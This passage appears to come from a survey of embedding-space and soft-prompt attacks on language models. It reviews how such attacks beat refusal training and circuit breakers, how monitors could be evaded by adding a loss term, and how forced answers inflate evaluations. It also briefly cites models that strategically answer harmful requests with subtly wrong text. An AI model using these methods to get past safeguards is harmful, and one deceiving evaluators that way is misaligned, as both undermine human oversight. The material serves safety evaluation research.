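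Plain-language translations of soft prompts also lose much of the effect. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a language model to read a soft prompt of 20 vectors and describe it in words. They used the descriptions as prompts on tasks absent from the translator's training. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 for overlap with the correct outputs, and the translations scored 0.22. Correct task descriptions written by humans scored close to the translations, so most of the loss comes from replacing vectors with ordinary instructions rather than from translation errors.

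These comparisons probably overstate the gap that matters for an upper bound, which is the gap between optimised vectors and the best text prompt, because the text prompts they use are readable instructions. The best text prompt might be an unreadable string that only a program would find, and neither study included a search for one.

Some attacks search a continuous space but convert each candidate into real text before the model reads it. Any success therefore proves that a text prompt can cause the behaviour, so these attacks again give a lower bound. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) found that the conversion step strongly affects the results. They estimated how often a randomly drawn prompt would lead a model to produce at least 20,000 tokens of output, which wastes computing power but is not harmful in content.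 Picking the nearest token to each random vector mostly yields strings of rare characters, while converting the vectors with a model trained on language yields recognisable, if odd, English.

| Model | Estimate from rare-character strings | Estimate from English-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% |

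With rare-character strings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks about 40 times less prone to the problem than GPT-5.4, but with English-like prompts the two are within a factor of 1.6. The estimates for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model change by about a factor of ten or somewhat less, in opposite directions. These estimates are frequencies, not maxima, so they don't test the upper-bound argument directly. They show that how a continuous search produces text affects the resulting risk figure and can even change the ranking of models.

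### Errors in opposite directions

If containment or search fails, the attack misses inputs that would have scored higher, and the estimate is too low. If attribution fails, the estimate is too high. In answer forcing, for example, the optimised vectors supply the wanted output, so the model can score well without having the relevant knowledge.

The two kinds of error can offset each other. Suppose the true best text score is 0.60, the attack brings out 0.40 of real capability, and forced answers add 0.25. The evaluator reports 0.65, which is above the true score only by luck. On another model with the same true scores, where forcing adds only 0.10, the same procedure would report 0.50 and understate the danger. Past cases in which the attack scored higher than every text prompt are therefore weak evidence that it gives an upper bound, until someone has ruled out answer forcing in those cases.

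Text prompts have a simpler form of the same problem, since anyone can paste an answer into a prompt and have the model repeat it. $S_{\text{text}}$ measures what a user would gain from the model only if $\mathcal{P}$ excludes prompts that already contain the answer.

The soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained are a harder case. 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each hold about a million trained numbers, and the training data were the expert's own correct solutions. The frozen model could plausibly already check intermediate results, and the soft prompt may only have made it do so more often. But a million numbers can also store a lot of information, and we can't tell from a higher test score how much of the improvement came from that information and how much from more frequent checking.

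### Long tasks, tools and conversations

Evaluators usually run these attacks on a single request and reply. Many of the dangers they worry about would involve long projects in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, or a person questions the model over many turns.

A model that scores well on single questions may still fail at a long project. If a project takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the project only 36 percent of the time. A model that scores poorly may still succeed, because it may be able to look up facts it can't recall with a search tool, and it may notice and correct its mistakes. If relevance fails, the estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

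Che and colleagues found a mismatch even between two biology tests. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 with results on a separate test from AISI. For most tampering attacks, including the embedding-space attack, success on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted the part of the AISI results that ordinary WMDP-Bio accuracy left unexplained. They conclude that tampering can be informative about other attacks on the same task without being informative about other tasks.

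A single-turn attack may not cover everything a person can do in a conversation. The person can choose the second message after reading the model's first reply, whereas the attack fixes its vectors before the model has written anything. To cover every conversational strategy, the evaluator would have to optimise new vectors at each turn. Che and colleagues also tested nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, with Cascade, a multi-turn text attack from the company Haize Labs. The success rates of their single-turn tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's but did not tend to be higher.

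When a model uses tools, the attack's vectors soon make up a small part of its input, as file contents, search results and the model's own notes accumulate. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for text. If prompts grow more slowly than answers, a prompt can have only a negligible effect on the average loss per token of a long enough answer, though it may strongly affect the opening.

The proof doesn't cover soft prompts, and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest that their influence can last a long time. On one mathematics model, 80 percent of the soft prompt's benefit remained when only the tokens of the reply could draw on it directly. Soft prompts also worked on multi-step tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs, one 32-billion-weight model solved 24.9 percent of the tasks without a soft prompt and 45.7 percent with one. The expert solved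 44.1 percent. Across 23 combinations of model and task, the soft prompt recovered at least 90 percent of the expert's gain in 22, where recovery is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{soft prompt}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

and each $A$ is a test score. The researchers picked some of the soft prompts by their results on the test itself, which makes the figures somewhat flattering, but an effect of this size would survive a fair correction.

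An attack on the input vectors can improve performance on long tasks if it optimises for whole successful attempts and not just for a compliant opening. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they had an expert model to supply the attempts. An evaluator testing whether a model could carry out a dangerous project usually has no such expert and no safe way to collect examples of success. If the evaluator did have such examples, training on them would raise the attribution problem again.

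### Proven bounds and conservative estimates

On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 1 is always an upper bound, but a useless one. To prove a tighter bound with an embedding-space attack, an evaluator would need an attack unconstrained enough for containment to hold and a guarantee on how far the search fell short of the optimum. Gradient descent doesn't provide that guarantee.

A conservative estimate is a weaker claim than an upper bound. It comes from a procedure whose results have usually been at or above the true value, or above the best value anyone has found. Che and colleagues make this kind of claim about fine-tuning, but not about embedding-space attacks. On 64 of 65 models that had gone through unlearning, the better of two types of fine-tuning raised WMDP-Bio accuracy at least as much as the best of five text attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also raised accuracy at least as much as a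 private text attack from AISI, which the developers of the other attacks had not seen.

That record is useful evidence, but it is weaker than 65 trials would suggest. All of the models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them are snapshots taken at eight stages of training with each of eight unlearning methods. Exceptions also rose from one to five when the text attack was unfamiliar, which is the situation the estimate is supposed to cover. Because the best text score is unknown, each success means only that fine-tuning beat the prompts somebody tried.

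Che and colleagues defend such stress tests by analogy with safety engineering, citing Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006). Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes and holds 30 in a test, it has a safety factor of 3. By the same reasoning, a model that withstands attacks on its vectors or weights should withstand attacks from people who can only type prompts.

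The analogy supports testing with more access than an attacker will have, but attacks differ from loads in two ways. First, loads of the same kind lie on one scale, so a beam that holds 30 tonnes will also hold 10. Attacks can't be ranked this way, since AISI's typed prompts achieved more than fine-tuning did on five of the 65 models. Second, engineers can measure how much weight they have put on a beam, but after a failed embedding-space attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model can resist the strongest such attack or the search failed to find it.

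## Attacks on models trained to refuse

Refusals are a good test of the search premise. If one embedding-space attack fails to make a model comply and another succeeds on the same weights, the first search missed vectors that work. Researchers have compared attacks this way on several open models and found that some published success rates were far below what a better attack could achieve.

### The first results

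Schwinn and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that comes with a model trained to judge whether a reply carries out a harmful request. They attacked Vicuna, Mistral 7B and Llama 2, as well as versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B protected by a defence called circuit breakers. For each request they optimised a separate soft prompt and generated a reply at each of 20 points spread over the optimisation. The attack counted as a success if the judge rated any of the 20 replies harmful. By this measure, it succeeded on every request with all five models and with the much larger Llama 3 70B.

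The Mistral checkpoint that the paper lists is a base model without refusal training, so a 100 percent success rate on it means little. Llama 2 is a harder test, and the February 2024 preprint of the same work gives more detail about it. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues used AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. On Llama 2, the success rate was 68.5 percent when they scored only the reply from the moment the attack first produced its target, the agreeing opening, and 100 percent when they counted a success at any point in the search. On Vicuna and Mistral, the two measures differed by at most seven percentage points.

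In almost a third of cases, Llama 2 began by agreeing but used a refusal phrase later in its reply. These replies did not count as compliance, even though the attack had produced the opening it optimises for.

More optimisation does not reliably produce a better soft prompt. In the preprint, soft prompts from the end of the search did worse than earlier ones. The researchers optimised universal soft prompts on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. On Llama 2, the last soft prompt succeeded between 67 and 91 percent of the time, depending on its length, while about 99 percent of the requests succeeded at some point in the search. The final paper finds that a lower loss generally goes with more toxic replies, but the soft prompt with the lowest loss is not always the best one.

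The list of refusal phrases probably caused errors too. On Mistral, most variants of the attack failed on the same twelve requests, eleven of which contain the word "illegal". The target usually repeats the request, so if the list included "illegal", the software would have scored even full compliance as a refusal.

The final version also tests universal attacks on unseen requests, using the HarmBench judge. The success rate was 91.6 percent on Llama 2, slightly above the 88.8 percent from fine-tuning. On models with circuit breakers, it was 97.5 percent for Mistral and 96.25 percent for Llama 3. These figures probably also count an attack as successful if any of several replies succeeds, since that is the paper's default measure. The researchers searched for longer on the models with circuit breakers and started from different vectors, so the higher rates don't show that those models were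 easier to break than Llama 2.

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether the attack damaged the text. They measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well, and found that replies under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of quality, because a reply that repeats one phrase can also have low perplexity. They did not check whether the replies were correct, and they list this as a limitation.

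They also applied a universal soft prompt to Llama 2 and asked it to write text jailbreaks for requests that the soft prompt had not been optimised on. The model generally declined to write them without the soft prompt, but with it wrote 200 candidates per request, and this method succeeded on 43.6 percent of the requests. Rounding soft prompts to the nearest tokens had not worked.

### Circuit breakers

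In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop harmful output even when an attack gets past the initial refusal. Their method trains a model so that its internal vectors become useless for continuing a harmful text, whatever prompt led to it.

The training uses a set of harmful texts $x_s$ and a set of ordinary texts $x_r$. Let $h_0(x)$ be the internal vectors of the original model on a text and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

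$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\, h(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|h_0(x_r) - h(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_s$ therefore turns the model's vectors for harmful text away from the directions that the original model used. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps its vectors for ordinary text where they were. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weight shifts from $\mathcal{L}_s$ towards $\mathcal{L}_r$ as training proceeds.

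On Llama 3 8B, this had little effect on ordinary use. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. When Zou and colleagues gave the model the opening of a harmful answer, its internal vectors diverged sharply from the original model's before it generated any text.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" reports results for an embedding-space attack that it describes as unrealistically strong. Circuit-breaker training cut the attack's success rate from 92.1 to 15.7 percent on Mistral 7B and from 80.4 to 9.6 percent on Llama 3 8B. An evaluator who treated the reduced rates as upper bounds would have concluded that someone typing prompts could get either trained model to comply with at most one in six harmful requests.

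Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the result. They noted that in other fields, continuous attacks without a size limit should succeed every time. They attacked the same two models again with three changes, using the original evaluation script.

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
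| Original attack, circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point, circuit breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting any of 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The original attack used ordinary gradient descent, and Schwinn and Geisler found that its results depended heavily on the step size. They replaced it with signed gradient descent. They also started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful English sentence instead of the single repeated character used in the original attack. When the search started from the repeated character, the models produced the target opening and then went on repeating that character.

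Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning, and they kept the first new starting sentence they tried. They expected further work to make the attack even more efficient. They changed the optimiser and the starting point together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

Zou and colleagues had also reported a rate of 7.9 percent for Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls. The re-evaluation covered only the other two models, so the Cygnet figure still comes from the same weak attack and is best read as a lower bound.

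### How gradients can mislead a search

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current vectors. Suppose a model reads a single number $v$, and its log-odds of complying are

$$z(v) = -3 + \frac{6}{1 + \exp(-10(v-2))}.$$

The probability of complying is 0.05 at $v = 0$, stays near that value until $v$ approaches 2, and then climbs steeply to 0.95. The gradient of the loss at 0 is about one ten-millionth. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the step size, so with a step size of 0.5 it needs more than a million steps to leave the flat region. Signed gradient descent moves $v$ by 0.5 at each step and reaches $v = 2.5$, where the probability is 0.95, in five steps.

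A researcher who stopped the ordinary search after a few thousand steps would report that the model complies 5 percent of the time under attack. The model would look robust only because its gradient was too small to guide the search.

Subtracting $0.01v$ from the log-odds tilts the plateau slightly, so the gradient at $v = 0$ points away from the solution. Both methods then move towards negative numbers and never reach it. A search that starts at 1.5 still succeeds, because the steep part of the curve outweighs the slight slope there. The result therefore depends on the starting point, not the optimiser.

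A search can also fail when its gradients are accurate but its objective is a poor proxy for the behaviour of interest. The standard loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt what comes after that opening, so an attack can bring the loss close to zero and still get a useless reply. This could explain the repeated characters that Schwinn and Geisler saw after a correct opening. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would wrongly think that the search had worked.

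Schwinn and Geisler cite a series of defences for image classifiers that also seemed strong until other researchers tested them with better attacks.

The problem is greater when an attack is not designed to overcome part of the defence. Zou and colleagues also tried small classifiers that monitor the model's internal vectors and stop the reply when they detect harmful content. With these in place, the embedding-space attack succeeded 12 to 17 percent of the time, but it was not designed to evade the classifiers, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the test. An attacker who knew about the classifiers could add a term to the loss that rewards evading them.

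### Better search and more chances

Roughly half of the rise from about 10 or 15 percent to 100 percent came from the new optimiser and starting point, which improved the search for each soft prompt and added 41.5 points on Mistral and 42.1 on Llama 3. The rest came from counting a request as successful if any of 20 replies succeeded, which added another 42.8 points on Mistral and 48.3 on Llama 3.

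The 20 replies came from successive points in the search, so each had a slightly different soft prompt. The extra gain therefore comes partly from having more chances to succeed and partly from trying several soft prompts instead of relying on the one where the search stopped.

If every reply complied with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

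$$1 - (1-q)^{20}.$$

With $q = 0.05$ this is 64 percent, and with $q = 0.2$ it is 99 percent. Neighbouring soft prompts resemble each other, so real replies are not independent and the benefit is usually smaller. Even so, a model can score 100 percent by this measure and still refuse most of the time.

An upper bound should count any success among the 20 replies, because the evaluator wants the maximum and an attacker with the weights can also try 20 times. The single-reply success rate better measures the attack's reliability, which matters when the attacker can't recognise a good reply. Someone who receives 20 different technical answers and lacks the expertise to pick out the correct one has gained less than counting any success suggests.

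Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly rated 2 percent of harmless replies as harmful, and did so independently, a model that never complied would appear to fail on 33 percent of requests. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand to guard against this. The judge had wrongly rated one of 20 randomly chosen replies as harmful, but other replies to the same request really were harmful. Of 20 replies that the judge had rated harmless, three were harmful. The check was small, but it gives no sign that the judge inflated the result.

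### Training against embedding-space attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. Fu and Wang write its objective as

$$\min_\theta \left\{ -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x + \delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, $y$ for a harmful reply and $\tilde{y}$ for a safe one. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful reply as probable as possible within the permitted radius. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe reply even under that perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this goal. The second term uses ordinary requests $x_u$ and their answers $y_u$ to keep the model from refusing everything.

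Fu and Wang's theory also links robustness to the embedding table. Their limit on the error is tighter when the table stretches its inputs by similar amounts in all directions. They therefore add a penalty for uneven stretching and report a better balance between usefulness and resistance to six common jailbreak attacks.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how the training combines its examples. The usual method averages the losses, so a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable may count for little. The new method, called WARDEN, gives more weight to high losses. Apart from a term that controls how far the weights may shift, it replaces the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ with

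$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(L_i/\tau)\right).$$

For losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2. The formula gives 2.43 when $\tau = 1$ and 2.93 when $\tau = 0.1$, so a small $\tau$ concentrates training on the worst case.

The researchers tested the trained models with direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated text attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate was 85 percent without the defence, 10 percent after ordinary embedding-space training, and just under 6 percent with WARDEN. GCG remained the most effective attack, at 32.5 percent after ordinary training and 17.5 percent with WARDEN. On a third model, Zephyr 7B, the average success rate was 1.25 percent after training that mixed text attacks with embedding perturbations, and adding WARDEN reduced it to zero.

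The gains were less consistent on Llama 3 8B, which was already hard to attack with text. The average attack success rate was 5 percent without the defence and 6.25 percent when the researchers repeated the ordinary embedding-space training. One version of WARDEN reduced the rate to zero, but that model answered only 65 percent of a set of harmless questions. Another version answered all of them and had an average attack success rate of 4.5 percent.

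All of these rates are based on 40 requests, so one request changes any single attack's rate by 2.5 percentage points. If an attack fails on 40 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. None of the four tests is an embedding-space attack, so the results show that training on perturbed embeddings can make a model much harder to break with text, but not that it resists an attacker who can supply any vectors.

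Zou and colleagues tested a Mistral model whose developers had trained it against GCG, a text attack. GCG succeeded on 7.8 percent of requests and the embedding-space attack on 46.3 percent, so the model's resistance to GCG carried over only partly to attacks on the vectors. The true maximum success rate is probably higher, since this same embedding-space attack performed so poorly on circuit breakers.

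Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also describe latent adversarial training, a related approach that perturbs a model's internal vectors instead of its input. They caution that WARDEN depends on the attacks used in training and does not guarantee resistance to very different ones. An embedding-space attack without a size limit may well be very different, since the training perturbations stay close to ordinary text.

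Such training could also make evaluation harder. It teaches the model to refuse under any perturbation within the permitted radius, which may create a plateau like the one in the example above. A search that starts from the original request would then start on the plateau. If the search failed, the evaluator would need to try distant starting points, several optimisers and other objectives before treating the failure as evidence about the model.

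### Results on newer models

Recent tests with stricter scoring report much lower rates than 100 percent. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* compares its in-place attack on the request's embeddings with the attack of Schwinn and colleagues. The models are Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, which dates from 2025. Each attack gets one final reply per request, and a reply counts as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both say so. The study also reports the share of replies without a refusal phrase. On 320 HarmBench requests, the results were:

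| Model | Schwinn and colleagues: no refusal phrase | Schwinn and colleagues: judged harmful | In-place attack: no refusal phrase | In-place attack: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 80.0% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.6% | 39.4% | 82.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 24.1% | 70.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2% | 16.9% | 93.8% | 50.0% |

On Llama 3.2, the older attack almost always removed the refusal, but the judges rated only about one reply in six harmful. Some replies in the study were just a title and a list of empty headings. Counting refusal phrases can also understate an attack's success. On AdvBench, the judges rated 73 percent of Qwen3's replies to the in-place attack harmful, but only 39 percent contained no refusal phrases.

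Schwinn and colleagues reported a 100 percent success rate on Llama 2, but this study measured 39.4 percent for their method on the same model. Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful if one judge accepted any of 20 replies, while this study allowed one reply and required two judges to agree. The requests also differed. Schwinn and colleagues used only HarmBench's standard set, whereas the full benchmark includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and judges looking for harmful content may not count replies to these as successes. Researchers presenting a new attack also have less reason to get the best results from a competing one.

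Part of the new attack's advantage comes from repeated attempts. When a reply contains a refusal phrase, the method starts again from the original embeddings with a different target, for up to four attempts in all. On Llama 2 and AdvBench, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 22 percent after one attempt to 60 percent after four. The optimiser was the same throughout, so an evaluator who used only the first target would have missed many requests on which the attack could work.

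About 36 percent of the HarmBench requests failed on all four models. The study suggests that these requests are uniformly harder. Small models may also lack the knowledge to answer some of them, in which case better optimisation would not help. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak search, a strict judge or a real lack of capability, and an evaluator cannot determine which from the rate alone.

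None of these embedding-space success rates comes from a 2026 model or from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. The largest model tested was Llama 3 70B, from 2024. Evaluators can't assume the figures apply to reasoning models, because the standard attack targets the first words of the reply, and a reasoning model may reconsider the request before it reaches them. An attack would need a target for the reasoning, the final reply or both. If an attack with the standard target failed, that would be weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could achieve.

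## Whether the output comes from the model or from the attack

When an embedding-space attack succeeds, the evaluator has to determine whether the output came from the model or from the attack. An attack can target the complete answer to a question, and with enough freedom the optimiser can make the model produce that answer even if it appeared nowhere in the training data. How much this answer forcing can distort an evaluation depends first on how much text the vectors can supply.

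### How much text one vector can dictate

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how long a text an attacker can force a model to produce, using eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attacks changed the vectors immediately after the embedding lookup, so they were embedding-space attacks despite the paper's title. The targets were strings of random tokens, which a model could not have learned or guessed.

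Fort recorded the target length at which the attack's success rate fell to 50 percent. This length, $t_{\max}$, followed a simple law:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of vectors the attacker controls, and $f$ is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change. The same vectors may have to produce different targets after different contexts, and $n$ is the number of these context-target pairs. The constant $\kappa$, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of tokens that one fully controlled vector can determine.

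| Model | Numbers per vector | Tokens dictated per vector ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |

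The last column comes from counting bits. A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $p$ bits, gives the attacker $dp$ bits to set. Picking one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the attacker needs $\chi$ input bits to fix each output bit, then

$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

For Pythia-70M, $dp$ is $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits and each token takes 15.6 bits. Dictating 24.2 tokens fixes about 378 bits, so $\chi$ is about 21.7. $\chi$ is between 15 and 29 for every model except Phi-1, so longer vectors generally let the attacker dictate more text.

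Fort also tried to make Pythia-70M produce random target tokens by replacing ordinary text tokens in its input. The attacker needed about eight input tokens to control each output token, but could control 24 output tokens with one free vector. The text search was greedy, choosing one token at a time, so a better search might narrow this 200-fold gap. Per input bit, text was 2.6 times as efficient. Vectors give the attacker more control because each one has thousands of bits to set, compared with about 16 for a token.

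The attack can force text that doesn't directly follow it. On Pythia-70M, the attack was just as strong with up to 100 random tokens in between, and one vector could still force about eight tokens from 2,000 tokens away.

### What a 20-vector soft prompt can hold

Newer models can recover far more text from a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a vector in front of a passage and optimised it until the frozen model could reproduce the passage. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted at least 99 percent of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books.

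The model might have memorised some of those books, so the researchers repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024, when the model had already been released. The result was again 1,568 tokens, compared with 792 for random dictionary words.

Random words are harder to reproduce because the model can't predict any of them, so the vector has to supply all the information. The vector contributed about the same amount in all three cases, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits on average. The model reproduced a passage in full whenever the vector could supply all the information that the model couldn't predict.

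These figures somewhat overstate how well the model would do when writing freely, because it received the correct preceding tokens at every step. Without them, one early mistake can lead to more. The figures are also well below the theoretical limit. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, enough in principle to encode about 1,931 tokens, but it added only about 426 correct tokens on average.

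Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. On Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 each, so 20 vectors should hold about 9,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold a novel of 120,000 tokens. At that rate, 20 vectors would hold about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 English words. If capacity grew in exact proportion from the single-vector result, 20 vectors would hold 31,000 tokens.

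Twenty vectors is a realistic size for an attack, and the largest that Schwinn and colleagues used in their tests on unlearned models. A soft prompt of that size could contain a long technical document word for word, or the answer key to a multiple-choice test. The key to 1,000 questions with four options takes only 2,000 bits, less than half of what one vector supplied in Llama-3.1-8B. Looking up an answer by its question is harder than reciting a text in order, and Fort's law implies that each additional context uses up some of the attack's capacity. But 20 vectors can supply about 90,000 bits, which leaves ample room for this extra demand.

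An attack may have a large capacity without using it. Optimised vectors can only acquire information from the requests, the targets and the model used in the optimisation. If the target is just an opening phrase that agrees to the request, it contains no technical answer for the vectors to store. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the attack was optimised on as well as how many vectors it had.

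### Reciting a fact the model never saw

Suppose two models are identical except that only one saw a particular chemical formula in training. An evaluator runs an answer-forcing attack on both, with the formula as the target, and both output it. The evaluator can't tell from this result which model had learned the formula.

In terms of probability, evidence should change an evaluator's belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If the evaluator gave a model a 30 percent chance of knowing the formula and the attack succeeds on every model, the chance is still 30 percent afterwards. Now suppose the attack's target leaves the formula out, and that the attack succeeds on 40 percent of models that know it and 1 percent of those that don't. A success then raises the chance to

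$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 0.94.$$

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) came close to running this thought experiment. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors who could not have appeared in the original training data of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each question, they optimised a soft prompt to produce the benchmark's answer, adding vectors until it worked. The attack on Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors when the model had not been trained on these authors, 2.95 after training on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after training and then unlearning by one of seven methods. The results for Llama 3 were just as close, and with a longer search one or two vectors were always enough.

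The researchers also forced the model to output strings of random characters. One vector produced 150 characters, which is longer than any text in the benchmark, and ten vectors produced more than 400. Some searches had to restart from a different random starting point, but none more than ten times.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such attacks are not a reliable test of whether unlearning has worked. The evidence is convincing for attacks that use the answer as the target. The success of such an attack doesn't, by itself, show that the model retained the answer. However, counting vectors is a coarse measure, with a spread larger than the average, so a finer measure might still show that a model recites familiar answers more readily.

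The criticism applies less to Schwinn and colleagues, whose targets in the unlearning tests did not include the answers. On TOFU, the target was always "Sure, the answer is", so any correct name that followed had to come from somewhere other than the target.

Skills are harder to attribute than facts. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained soft prompts for small networks that predict coin flips. In one task, the network estimated each new coin's bias from the flips so far. After eight heads in ten flips, for example, the best prediction for another head is 9/12, or 75 percent. With a soft prompt of six vectors, a transformer with random, untrained weights made nearly optimal predictions on sequences it had not seen.

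The network had learned nothing about coins, and the soft prompt could not have stored the new sequences. The prompt made the network's random weights carry out a simple procedure. The predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those used for tuning, and the same method hardly worked on an LSTM, an older type of network. Estimating a coin's bias is also far simpler than planning a laboratory procedure. Despite these limits, the result shows that success on new questions does not prove that a model had a skill before the attack.

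The same study found a limit to what soft prompts can add. The researchers took networks trained on coins of every bias and tried to adapt them to a mixture of exactly two coins. No soft prompt produced the best possible predictions, even at four times the length, but some forms of weight training did. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier work by Petrov and colleagues, who found that trained prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but can't teach it new ones. Because the study's two results support different conclusions, evaluators have to test for each task whether the output comes from the model or from the attack.

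### Compliant answers that are wrong or empty

The tests on Dolphin showed that an attack can also make a model's answers worse. Schwinn and colleagues did not measure whether models fabricate more of their answers when an attack is optimised to make them begin by agreeing to the request.

Some results suggest that optimizing an attack for an agreeing opening might make the answer that follows less accurate. With a universal soft prompt of one vector, a model that had gone through unlearning correctly answered 25.5 percent of questions about Harry Potter. With 20 vectors, the share fell to 16.4 percent. More vectors can only make the agreeing opening easier to produce, so the extra freedom apparently made the content worse.

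*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) finds that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations and proposes separate checks for factual accuracy and for whether the output works. Some newer models may also refuse by giving bad answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong, and finds that more capable models do this better. A judge that looks for harmful-sounding content would count such a reply as a successful attack.

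Measuring the loss of quality is difficult when only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics, then applied eight attacks and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost when the model does answer:

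$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

In this formula, $A_{\text{attacked}}$ counts only the questions on which the attack overcame the refusal. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9 percent of the school mathematics problems. PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, had a tax of 91 percent, leaving about 8 percent correct. Fine-tuning the refusal away reduced accuracy only slightly, as did an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The model could therefore still solve the problems, and PAIR had failed to elicit that ability.

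The tax had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded. Two attacks could each overcome refusal on 95 percent of the school problems, one with no tax and the other with a tax of 91 percent. The model would then solve 89 percent of all the problems under the first attack and 8 percent under the second, a difference that success rates alone would not show. Moving to the 405-billion-weight model did not reduce the tax, and harder mathematics did not consistently raise it.

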